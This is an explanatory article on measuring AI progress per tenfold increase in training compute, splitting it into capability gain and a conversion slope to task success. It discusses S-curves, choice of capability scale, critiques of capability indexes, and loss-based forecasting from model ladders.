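# Splitting AI progress per tenfold increase in training compute into capability gain and conversion to task success

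## What the split measures and why anyone makes it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them, mostly by having the model predict vast amounts of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps records on AI models, uses this rule to estimate the model's training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

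Models trained with more compute usually succeed at more tasks, but the improvement varies widely between tests. Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times the compute of its previous one, and the new model scores 12 points higher on one test but barely improves on another. These scores alone don't show whether the model became much more capable or the first test is just more sensitive at that level. Epoch AI found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Scores rose by around 12 points per tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP, while most models trained with less compute than that did little better than guessing.

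School tests can show the same pattern. Suppose a pupil takes three tests before and after a year of mathematics lessons. The times-tables score rises from 97 to 98, algebra from 40 to 70, and calculus from 2 to 3. The same year of learning produced all three gains. They differ because the pupil had almost nothing left to gain on times tables, calculus was still too hard, and algebra was at a level where a year's learning could raise the score a lot. The gain on any one test is therefore a poor measure of how much the pupil learned.

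The usual way out is to treat the improvement as a product:

total change = capability gain × conversion slope

The total change is the rise in success on a task when training compute goes up tenfold. The capability gain is how much the same increase in compute raises a capability score, a single number meant to capture how able a model is across tasks. The conversion slope is the rise in success on the task per unit of that score, for models at a given level. If ten times more compute adds 4 units of capability, and each unit adds 3 points on one test and a quarter of a point on another, the test scores rise by 12 points and 1 point. If the capability score can be trusted, the split explains why the same increase in compute raises one test score more than the other.

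### The quantities involved

Researchers state gains per tenfold increase in compute, or order of magnitude, because improvements of a given size have tended to require multiplying compute by a constant factor rather than adding a constant amount. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP takes 9 × 10^24 additional operations, and the next tenfold step takes ten times as many, often for a gain of comparable size. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, such gains fall close to a straight line. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, stated this pattern as a general rule, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* disputes his claim because it assumes that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence, which the essay argues nobody has justified. The same objection applies to every capability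 score discussed below.

Task success is easier to define. The task success rate is the share of attempts at a task, or of tasks in a set, that meet a stated standard, such as 60 problems solved out of 100. Percentage points are a poor unit for changes in this rate near 0% or 100%. When Epoch AI compared generations of OpenAI's GPT models, it reported gains in percentage points for simplicity but warned that the measure is imperfect, giving a rise from 90% to 95% as an example. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has nine successes for each failure, and at 95% it has nineteen, so the odds of success more than double. A rise from 50% to 55% increases the odds by only about a fifth. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, reflect this difference and have no upper or lower limit.

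There is no agreed choice of capability score. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first, text-prediction stage of training. OpenAI tracks this quantity under the name perplexity. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* treats it as the main measure of what underlies a model's abilities, but says it does not directly correspond to any task people care about. Another candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, allowing for differences in their difficulty. Epoch AI currently fits the index to 59 benchmarks and reports it for 264 models.

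### Physical and effective compute

"Training compute" is also ambiguous, because methods improve and a given number of operations achieves more than it used to. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting exercise from 2023, separates "physical FLOP", the operations that hardware and money make available, from "effective FLOP", the physical FLOP a developer would have needed for the same performance if algorithms had not improved. Similarly, if a new car goes twice as far per litre as an old one, 20 physical litres of fuel in the new car count as 40 effective litres.

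Effective compute can quickly outgrow physical compute. An article in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter gives a best guess that better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, a developer that kept its physical training compute constant for a year would still increase its effective compute tenfold. Anthropic seems to have moved in that direction. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some frontier models, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that much of the recent gain came from algorithms.

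"Per tenfold compute" therefore means different things under the two counts. Suppose a developer's new model uses a little over three times the physical compute of the last one, which is half of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, and better methods supply another half step. If the model scores 6 points higher on some test, it has gained 6 points per tenfold increase in effective compute and 12 per tenfold increase in physical compute. Both figures correctly describe the same release. The ambiguity disappears in a controlled experiment, where researchers train small and large models by the same methods and both counts rise together. It is greatest in comparisons of models from different years.

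Effective compute is also harder to measure than its definition suggests, because someone has to decide what counts as "the same performance". *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the answer could depend on the benchmark. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) shows how widely results can vary. It expresses each improvement made after initial training as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a model without the improvement would need to perform as well as a model with it. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions, the gain was more than 3,900 times on instruction following and more than 130 times on some other language tests, but there was no gain on many others, so no single number describes how much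 effective compute the tuning added. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that the early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an advantage equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That estimate is based on three tests of science and mathematics and may not apply to other tasks, such as writing.

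The multiplier also depends on the size of the training run. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a design is worth 1.1 times the compute at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times at 10^25. The Epoch AI newsletter reports that in a small-scale experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a measured advantage over an older design of 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that some scale-dependent methods made small models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew.

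If effective compute means the compute that older methods would have needed to reach the same capability score, then a chart of that score against effective compute is the older methods' curve. A better method moves a model further along the curve but cannot make it steeper. The capability gain per tenfold increase in effective compute therefore depends only on the older methods, and progress appears only in how many tenfold increases developers achieve each year. When the gain is measured per tenfold increase in physical compute, a better method can raise the gain itself.

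### What forecasters want from the split

Forecasters make the split partly because they can say more about future compute than about future test scores. Compute depends on budgets, chip prices and construction plans, which are all documented. For a task that no model can yet do, every score so far is zero, and extrapolating from those scores predicts only more zeros. Old tests are little help, since models soon come close to full marks on them. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) observes that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the AI systems of 2027 or 2035 when the benchmarks hard enough to challenge them do not exist yet. Past scores on one test also don't show when scores on another will start to rise. Someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 could have made a decent guess about speech recognition in 2015, but would have had no way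 to tell that reading comprehension would start improving quickly after 2016.

A capability score gives the forecaster a measure that was already changing. The forecaster predicts compute, estimates the capability it should bring, and then converts that capability into success on the task of interest. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) covers the step from compute to capability. Its score is time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The paper models time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, with investment in compute also feeding algorithmic progress, to estimate what happens if compute growth slows before 2030. Converting capability into task success is the less reliable step in any such forecast. For a task with no successes on record,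 the forecaster has to estimate how quickly success rises with capability from other tasks that seem similar, and they may not be.

The split also helps distinguish slower progress from a saturated test, one on which models already score near the maximum. If scores rise from 96% to 97%, the models may have stalled, or they may be improving as fast as ever on a test that leaves little room for higher scores. Sudden jumps are also ambiguous. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* imagines a model whose score on FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, rises by 20 percentage points, or 60 problems. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems all required. In the second case, the capability gain was modest and the conversion slope at that point was very steep.

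Capability scores are already used to argue about the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. The ECI spans many tests, which makes it better evidence of a speed-up than any one test. But Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure gives equal gains in capability equal gains in score, and that test designers build new benchmarks to tell current models apart, so a bend in the trend could come from the tests. Gains in time horizon are also hard to measure. METR, the nonprofit that publishes time horizons, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader. As Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the model solved some of the hardest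 tasks METR had, and the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, so nobody could say how much better it was than earlier models, though it was clearly better.

Lewis's objection seems strongest against claims about speed, such as "progress has doubled", which need a scale with equal steps. A forecast of success on a particular task requires only that the score rise predictably with compute and that success rise predictably with the score, even if equal steps in the score don't represent equal gains in capability.

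### A shared structure under several names

The split appears in several literatures, often without cross-reference, and has no agreed name or founding paper. Studies of scaling laws, the regularities that link compute to performance, predict loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Benchmark indexes estimate a model's capability together with the difficulty of each test. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* measures capability in standard deviations of human skill, roughly a model's standing among people who do the same work. The *ADELE technical blog* replaces the single number with a profile of a model's abilities, which it compares with the demands of each task on 18 dimensions.

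These papers use "capability" to mean different things, and the choice of meaning determines whether an improvement counts as capability gain or as better conversion to task success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Suppose two models share the same pretraining and only one goes on to reinforcement learning, after which it solves many more programming tasks. If capability is measured by pretraining loss, the capability gain is zero and the whole improvement counts as a change in how loss converts into success. If capability is measured by a benchmark index, most of the improvement counts as capability gain.

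## What the mathematics allows: the product, the S-curve and the choice of scale

Capability gain and conversion slope are multiplied because of the chain rule from calculus. If a car burns 6 litres of petrol per 100 kilometres and petrol costs £1.50 a litre, driving 100 kilometres costs £9, the product of the two rates. In the split, capability links training compute to task success as petrol links distance to cost.

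To state this exactly, let x be the logarithm of training compute to base 10, so that a tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to x. Let C be the capability score and p the success rate on some task. Then

dp/dx = dC/dx × dp/dC

The left-hand side is the change in success per tenfold increase in compute. On the right, dC/dx is the capability gain and dp/dC is the conversion slope. The equation holds for any smooth relationships between these quantities, so no experiment could refute it. A researcher has to assume a shape for at least one of the two parts to learn anything from it.

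### The S-curve

For conversion, the usual choice is an S-shaped curve. Success stays near zero while a task is far too hard for the model, climbs quickly once capability comes close to the task's difficulty, and levels off near 100%. Item response theory, the branch of educational measurement that estimates people's ability from their answers to test questions, has a standard formula for this curve:

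p = σ(a(C − D))

D is the difficulty of the task, on the same scale as capability, and a is the steepness of the curve. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a rate between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, z is zero and the model succeeds half the time. Psychologists call the steepness "discrimination". It controls how fast the chance of a correct answer rises with ability at the midpoint of the curve (*Measurement Induced Confounding*, 2026).

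*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same curve to whole benchmarks, where its steepness reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, the curve is steep, because models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them over a short range of capability. The curve is gentler for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks.

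On the log-odds scale the S-curve becomes a straight line, because the log-odds of success equal a(C − D). Each unit of capability therefore adds a to the log-odds, wherever the model starts. In terms of the success rate itself, the conversion slope is a·p(1−p), so

gain in success per tenfold compute = a·p(1−p) × capability gain

Because of the factor p(1−p), the same capability gain can raise test scores by different amounts. The factor is largest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 5% or 95% it is 0.0475, less than a fifth as much.

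If three tasks each have a steepness of 1 and ten times more compute adds 1 unit of capability, the extra compute multiplies the odds of success on each task by e, or about 2.7.

| Success before | Odds before | Odds after | Success after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 1 to 7 | 12.5% | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 52 to 1 | 98% | 3 points |

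The capability gain was identical for the easy and middle tasks, but the last column on its own can suggest that the extra compute did seven times as much for the middle one. The column also doesn't show that failures on the easy task fell from 50 to 19 in every 1,000 attempts, which could matter more to a user than the middle task's 23-point gain if each failure has serious consequences.

The formula is exact only for small steps. Applied to a full tenfold increase in compute, it gives a gain of 4.75 points at both 5% and 95%, but the true gains are 7.5 and 3 points. The error arises because the curve gets steeper as a model improves from 5% and flatter as it improves from 95%. For a step this large, it is safer to add the gain in log-odds and convert the result back into a success rate.

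The S-curve also often needs a small correction to fit real tests. A model with no ability scores 25% on four-option questions by guessing, and Ho and colleagues note that errors in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model below 100%. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, the S-curve spans only 75 percentage points, so every slope is three-quarters as large and the midpoint is at 62.5%.

Relating capability to compute also requires an assumption. Ho and colleagues use a straight line, C = k·log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the rate at which capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore brings the same capability gain. Algorithmic progress that raises b adds capability at every scale without changing this gain, but progress that raises k makes the gain larger. Ho and colleagues assume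 that all algorithmic progress raises b, because they had too little data to test the alternative.

### Why the data do not fix the scale

Suppose a researcher knows the training compute of several models and their scores on one test, and finds that the log-odds of success rise by 1 per tenfold increase in compute. A capability gain of 1 with a steepness of 1 fits these results. So does a gain of 2 with a steepness of one-half, or any other pair of positive values whose product is 1. Statisticians call this an identification problem because the data cannot determine which values are right.

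A second test lets the researcher compare the steepness of the two tests. If its log-odds rise by 2 over the same range of compute, it must be twice as steep as the first test. The researcher still cannot say how steep either one is, because doubling every capability and difficulty score while halving every steepness leaves all the predictions unchanged. Adding the same constant to all capabilities and difficulties also leaves the predictions unchanged.

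Epoch AI has rescaled its own scores in this way. In the paper by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scores about 2.6, which is 0.7 or 0.8 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the Claude version. On the published ECI, GPT-5 scores 150 and the gap is 20 points. The capability gain per tenfold increase in compute is therefore about 25 times larger on the published scale, and each benchmark's conversion slope is about 25 times smaller.

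Changing the units of a capability scale is harmless as long as everyone knows which units are in use, but stretching the scale unevenly causes more trouble. For example, three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, might succeed on a task 27%, 50% and 73% of the time. One researcher could give them capability scores of 1, 2 and 3, and another could give them 2, 4 and 8, which puts them in the same order.

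| | Capability scores | Capability gains | Conversion slopes, in points per unit | Total gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 1, 2, 3 | 1, then 1 | 23, then 23 | 23 points, then 23 |
| Stretched scale | 2, 4, 8 | 2, then 4 | about 12, then about 6 | 23 points, then 23 |

On the first scale, compute brings steady capability gains that convert into success at a constant rate, while on the stretched scale capability accelerates and each further unit of it adds less success. Both scales fit the three success rates exactly. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the models multiplies the capability gain at each point by some factor and divides the conversion slope by the same factor.

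Two well-known measures of AI progress are related in much this way. Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon is roughly an exponential function of its capability score, a relationship that accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon. According to Epoch AI, 5 points on the ECI corresponded to about one doubling of time horizon when the index launched. Linear growth on the index therefore means exponential growth in time horizon, and people who disagree about whether AI progress is steady or explosive may only be disagreeing about which measure to plot.

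Psychologists met the same problem in human tests. Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, examined six sets of test results and found that harder questions tended to have steeper curves. Lord also showed that a suitable transformation of the ability scale removes this pattern. Stretching the top of the scale makes the hard questions' curves less steep and moves the ablest people further apart, so what looked like better conversion now appears as larger differences in ability.

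### What fixes the scale in practice

Researchers choose a scale by convention, most commonly by fixing the shape of the curve. If every test must follow the logistic curve, they can choose only the scale's zero and unit. The second researcher can no longer use the scores 2, 4 and 8, because the curves plotted against them would not be logistic.

For a single test, this amounts to a definition, since some stretching of the scale will make almost any steadily rising curve logistic. With many tests, it becomes a factual claim that the same stretching works for all of them. That claim could be false, though it may be hard to check. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted their benchmark scores as well as the S-curve did. On the S-curve, going from 73% to 88% takes the same capability gain as going from 27% to 50%, but on the straight line it takes only about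 two-thirds as much.

Psychologists still disagree about how much this convention achieves. *Test Scaling and Value Added* (2012), a review for social scientists who use test scores to judge schools, concludes that item response theory gives equal-interval scales under the right conditions, but finds contradictory statements throughout the literature. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, cites the opposing view, that any order-preserving transformation of the scores yields an equally valid model. The disagreement seems to depend on whether the curves may change along with the scores. If they may, every stretched scale predicts the same answers as the original. Requiring the curves to stay logistic rules out most stretched scales, but only because someone chose the logistic curve.

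An anchor then fixes the zero and the unit of the scale. Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Anchors make scores comparable between versions of an index, but they don't affect whether the distances between models are meaningful.

Another way to space the scale is to define a task's level by the share of the world's population that would succeed at it, as Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) do in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. If each level stands for a factor of ten, one person in ten can do a level 1 task, one in a hundred a level 2 task and one in a thousand a level 3 task. No test has sampled the whole world, so they took results from school assessments and other human tests and had a language model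 estimate how everyone else would do.

A human scale is easier to interpret than an index value, but its spacing still depends on a choice. Going from the best tenth of people to the best hundredth is one level, and so is going from the best hundredth to the best thousandth. If skill follows a bell curve, these two steps are about 1.04 and 0.76 standard deviations, the unit Redwood Research uses. Predicting a gain of one standard deviation per tenfold increase in compute is therefore different from predicting a gain of one level, even though both scales rank people identically.

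### What survives rescaling

The total change in success does not depend on the capability scale, because the factor that enlarges one part shrinks the other. The ranking of models also stays the same under any order-preserving change of scale.

Comparisons between tasks also don't depend on the choice of scale, provided they are made at the same level of capability. Suppose a model is at 50% on two tasks, one with a steepness of 2 and the other with a steepness of 1. The conversion slopes are 50 and 25 points per unit. Doubling the capability scale halves them to 25 and 12.5, and any uneven stretching would also divide both by the same number. On every scale, success on the first task rises twice as fast as on the second. The split is therefore reliable for the question it began with, which was why the same extra compute raises one test score more than another.

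The same goes for comparisons between models of equal capability. Two models with the same score on one scale have the same score on all of them. A claim such as "this model matched its predecessor with a sixth of the compute" therefore doesn't depend on the spacing of the scale's units, which is why Ho and colleagues can estimate algorithmic progress without explaining what a capability score of 3 means. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks quality-adjusted prices for AI services, makes the more limited point that the zero and unit of its own capability scale are arbitrary and don't affect its price index.

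Stretching the capability scale unevenly can change how gains at different levels compare. As the example with three models shows, whether the step from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP added more capability than the step before it depends on the scale. Unfortunately, people often ask about diminishing returns to compute in these terms. If they ask about success on a particular task instead, everyone can check the answer.

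### When both parts change at once

So far we have assumed that the conversion curve stays fixed as capability rises, but both can change between released models. A developer might train a more capable model and also give it better tools, so that each unit of capability adds more to the success rate on some task. The split of the gain between capability and conversion is then ambiguous, even if everyone agrees on the scale.

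If the difficulty is zero, the log-odds of success are a × C. The old model has a = 1 and C = 1, so its log-odds are 1, which is a success rate of 73%. The new model has a = 1.5 and C = 2, so its log-odds are 3, which is a success rate of 95%. How much of the increase of 2 in log-odds came from capability?

If capability changes first, it rises from 1 to 2 while the steepness is 1, and contributes 1. The rise in steepness then contributes another 1. If the steepness changes first, it contributes 0.5, because capability is still 1. Capability then rises at a steepness of 1.5 and contributes 1.5. Capability therefore gets half the credit in the first order and three-quarters in the second.

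The split is ambiguous because the two improvements reinforce each other. The capability gain alone would have added 1 and the higher steepness alone 0.5, but together they add 2. The extra 0.5 exists only because both happened, so it can't be credited to either one alone.

A common solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. It averages what each contributor adds over all the orders in which they could be added. Here it gives capability 1.25 and steepness 0.75, splitting the extra 0.5 equally. The rule treats both parts alike and its shares add up to the total, but it is a convention for sharing credit, and the shares don't show what the developer would have gained by making only one of the changes. Anyone deciding between more compute and better tools needs those separate gains, 1 for capability and 0.5 for steepness.

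A steeper curve raises success only for models whose capability exceeds the difficulty of the task, and lowers it for models that fall short. For a model 1 unit below the difficulty, raising the steepness from 1 to 1.5 lowers the log-odds of success from −1 to −1.5, so the success rate falls from 27% to 18%.

### The argument that AI capability has no good y-axis

All of this assumes that there is a capability score suitable for the split. Lewis disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. A good axis would be an interval scale, on which equal steps always stand for equal amounts, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Calling one model "twice as capable" as another would require a ratio scale, which also has a true zero.

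Lewis's argument rests on two links that every capability score needs. The score must reflect what the test measures, such as skill at answering mathematics questions, and that skill must reflect what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. Loose links are enough to rank pupils, and one who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4. Measuring how much better requires much tighter links, and hardly anyone would say that the first pupil is 50% better. Running speed has good units and helps a footballer, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

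Treating equal steps as equal gains is hardest to justify for benchmark scores. A score of zero rarely means complete inability, 100% rarely means mastery, and the value of each point in between depends on the use. An autopilot may be useless until it is almost perfectly reliable, so most of the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. A system that attempts scientific breakthroughs could be transformative even if it succeeds only occasionally.

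Elo ratings, which chess players use, do better. A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, whether the players are beginners or masters. The formula is almost the same as the S-curve, with an opponent's rating in place of a task's difficulty. This works for chess because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning at it, which isn't true of skills outside competitions. A model that beats another in 99.9% of programming contests has odds of winning of about 1,000 to 1, but few people would call it 1,000 times better at programming. Even in chess, where the best programs never lose to humans, it would be odd to call them infinitely better.

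Capability indexes such as the ECI use the same mathematics but let benchmarks differ in steepness. They therefore lose a useful property of Elo, that an extra unit of capability adds the same log-odds on every test. It instead adds more on steeper benchmarks, and the index becomes a weighted mixture. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with identical accuracy can then receive different ability scores if their mistakes fall on questions of different steepness.

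Lewis's main objection to indexes is that they assume every benchmark's curve has the same shape. Which shape the benchmarks share matters little for the overall picture, and Lewis finds that replacing ECI values with simple rankings produces a similar chart. But the distances between models depend on the shape being the same, and without that assumption only the order of the models remains. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all relate to general capability in the same way.

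The benchmarks also change as the models do. In Lewis's analysis of Epoch AI's data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the new reasoning models were good at. Lewis suspects that this exaggerated the 2024 speed-up in the ECI, but calls the evidence far from conclusive. One alternative explanation for the difference in steepness is that most of the models in the data are recent and score near the maximum on older tests, which makes those tests look less steep than they are.

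If the newer, harder benchmarks are steeper, Lord's remedy would instead stretch the top of the scale until the difference disappears, which would make recent capability gains look even larger. The same steepness figures can therefore justify a correction in either direction, depending on whether one attributes the difference to the choice of tests or to the spacing of the scale.

Pretraining loss doesn't need invented units, because it measures prediction error directly. Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which is measured in milliseconds and related to intelligence, though nobody thinks that reacting twice as fast means being twice as clever. Time horizon also has natural units, but treating them as units of capability gives strange results. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the time horizon of Opus 4.5, so if capability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would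 be a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

### Replies to the argument

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, although other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. This is partly true by construction. If the S-curve is right, 10 points add the same log-odds on a given benchmark wherever a model starts. But it doesn't follow that people will find the two rises equally impressive, and some evidence suggests they don't. Ho and colleagues put the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1 unit, while many users thought the earlier step was bigger. Ho and colleagues suggest that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data made the estimates for older models unreliable. Lewis's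 explanation is that the distances come from the model's assumptions and don't measure impressiveness.

A commenter on *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay with a similar argument, offers a more practical defence by asking whether a trend that has been straight so far tends to stay straight, even on a warped axis. If it does, a forecaster can use the axis without believing that its units are real. In the example with three models, the scores 1, 2 and 3 form a straight line, which continues to 4, or a success rate of 88%, after another tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster who instead drew a straight line through the last two stretched scores, 4 and 8, would expect 12, or only 83%. Rescaling leaves the fit to past results unchanged but changes straight-line forecasts. Because the stretched scores were never on a straight line, past data give a reason to prefer the first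 scale here, but only for prediction, and that reason would no longer hold if the trend bent.

Hernández-Orallo tries to build the kind of scale that Lewis says is missing. In the test, models continue sequences whose difficulty is calculated before any tested model attempts them. The calculation searches for the hint that enables a small reference language model to produce the right continuation with the lowest sum of the hint's information, in bits, and the logarithm of the number of tokens the reference model uses. Each extra bit doubles the work of a systematic search for the answer, so the scale has a true zero and equal steps. The twelve language models tested did worse as the calculated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79, and their ability scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the ECI.

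This removes the dependence on which models take the test, an advance over indexes, but introduces a dependence on the reference model. The shortest full description of one sequence was 272 bits long with one reference model and 234 with another. Lewis's second link also remains unresolved, because a model that can solve puzzles of twice as many bits need not be twice as good at programming or medicine.

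Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand differently, and scientists arrived at a common scale only after a long back-and-forth between theory and measurement. Lewis accepts that AI measurement could follow the same path, and sees the regular relationship between compute and loss as a possible starting point. A commenter on Lewis's essay adds that even on a settled temperature scale, the importance of a degree depends on the context, since one degree is a large change near absolute zero, while a cosmologist may care only about changes of a million degrees. Engineers deal with this by checking whether the quantities they can measure predict the outcomes they need.

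Until a better scale exists, Lewis recommends asking about specific outcomes and measuring each in its own terms, with economic indicators as the least bad summary. The price customers will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, though it may not show how much more capable the new model is. Where the outcome can already be observed, this advice favours measuring the total gain over splitting it into capability gain and conversion to task success. It helps less with tasks that no model can do yet.

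## Controlled training runs: from compute to loss to accuracy

A developer that trains its own models can avoid some of these problems. It can train small and large models with the same recipe, so that they differ mainly in compute. It can also use loss as the capability score, because loss keeps improving even while models still fail every attempt at a hard task.

Two-stage prediction uses both advantages. The developer trains a series of small models, called a ladder, and uses it to forecast a much larger model's performance on a task before paying to train that model.

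### How two-stage prediction works

The developer varies the compute from one model in the ladder to the next but keeps the data source and the design the same. For each model it records the success rate on the task and the validation loss, which is the loss on text that the model did not see in training. It then fits a curve to the losses:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss, and C is training compute, not capability. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. The rest of the formula is the gap between a model's loss and E. A scales the gap, and α determines how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gap by 10^(−α).

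The developer also needs an accuracy curve, which relates success on the task to loss. This is usually the S-curve from the previous section, with loss in place of the capability score and the direction reversed because lower loss is better. To forecast a larger model's success rate, the developer reads its loss off the loss curve, then the success rate at that loss off the accuracy curve. The steepness of the loss curve gives the capability gain, and the steepness of the accuracy curve gives the conversion slope.

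For an example with real losses, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted a loss curve to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. Their formula has separate terms for parameters and training tokens. For models that train on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of compute, it works out at about

L = 1.35 + 1.77 × (C / 10^19)^(−0.18)

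Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about a third of the loss above the floor of 1.35. The accuracy curve in this example is invented. Suppose a model with a loss of 2.2 succeeds on some task half the time, and each further fall of 0.1 in loss adds 0.4 to the log-odds of success.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Fall in loss | Success rate | Gain in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
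| 10^18 | 4.03 | | 0.07% | |
| 10^19 | 3.12 | 0.91 | 2.5% | 2 points |
| 10^20 | 2.52 | 0.60 | 22% | 19 points |
| 10^21 | 2.12 | 0.40 | 58% | 36 points |
| 10^22 | 1.86 | 0.26 | 80% | 22 points |

The capability gain shrinks with each tenfold increase in compute, but the gain in success rate grows from 2 points to 36 before it falls again. Loss improved most between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP, but the success rate barely moved, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen almost no benefit from the extra compute.

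### Early uses

A well-known use of the method is in Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models. Meta used a narrower kind of loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the correct answers to the benchmark's own questions. It related this loss to training compute, then used an S-curve to convert the loss into accuracy. Its forecast for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly below the largest model's actual score.

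The term "ladder" comes from *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They forecast the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model from a ladder that took about 1% as much compute to train. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tests and less accurate on four others. Like Meta, they used the loss on the correct answer. This suits multiple-choice tests, where the correct answer is fixed text, but it is less clear which loss to use when a model has to write a program, because many different programs would pass.

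### Whether loss is enough

Two-stage prediction assumes that models with the same loss have the same chance of success, regardless of how they reached that loss. If so, loss is a sufficient capability score, meaning that once a developer knows a model's loss, its size and training data don't help predict its success.

Qin and colleagues found some of the best evidence for this. They trained models on fresh text, on the same text several times over, and on a mixture of the text and another language model's paraphrases of it. When they plotted the models' average accuracy on five language tests against validation loss, all the runs fell on a single curve. The paraphrases apparently didn't help with question answering more than expected from the loss, even though many of them were written as questions or lists of frequently asked questions. In terms of the split, repetition and paraphrasing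 changed how much capability a given amount of compute produced, but not how much success each unit of capability added.

This was a fairly easy check, since all the text came from one collection and the paraphrases had much the same content as the originals. An average over five tests can also hide differences between them. On harder tests, such as the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, models this small almost always fail, so Qin and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the correct response, in bits per byte. Again the runs fell on one curve. But this shows only that one kind of loss predicts another, not that either would predict the success rate of a model large enough to solve the problems.

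Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at tasks one at a time and found much less regularity. They checked whether scores on 46 tasks from earlier training runs followed a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. Only 18 (39%) came close. On the rest, scores got worse as loss improved, changed direction, showed no trend, varied too much to reveal one, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

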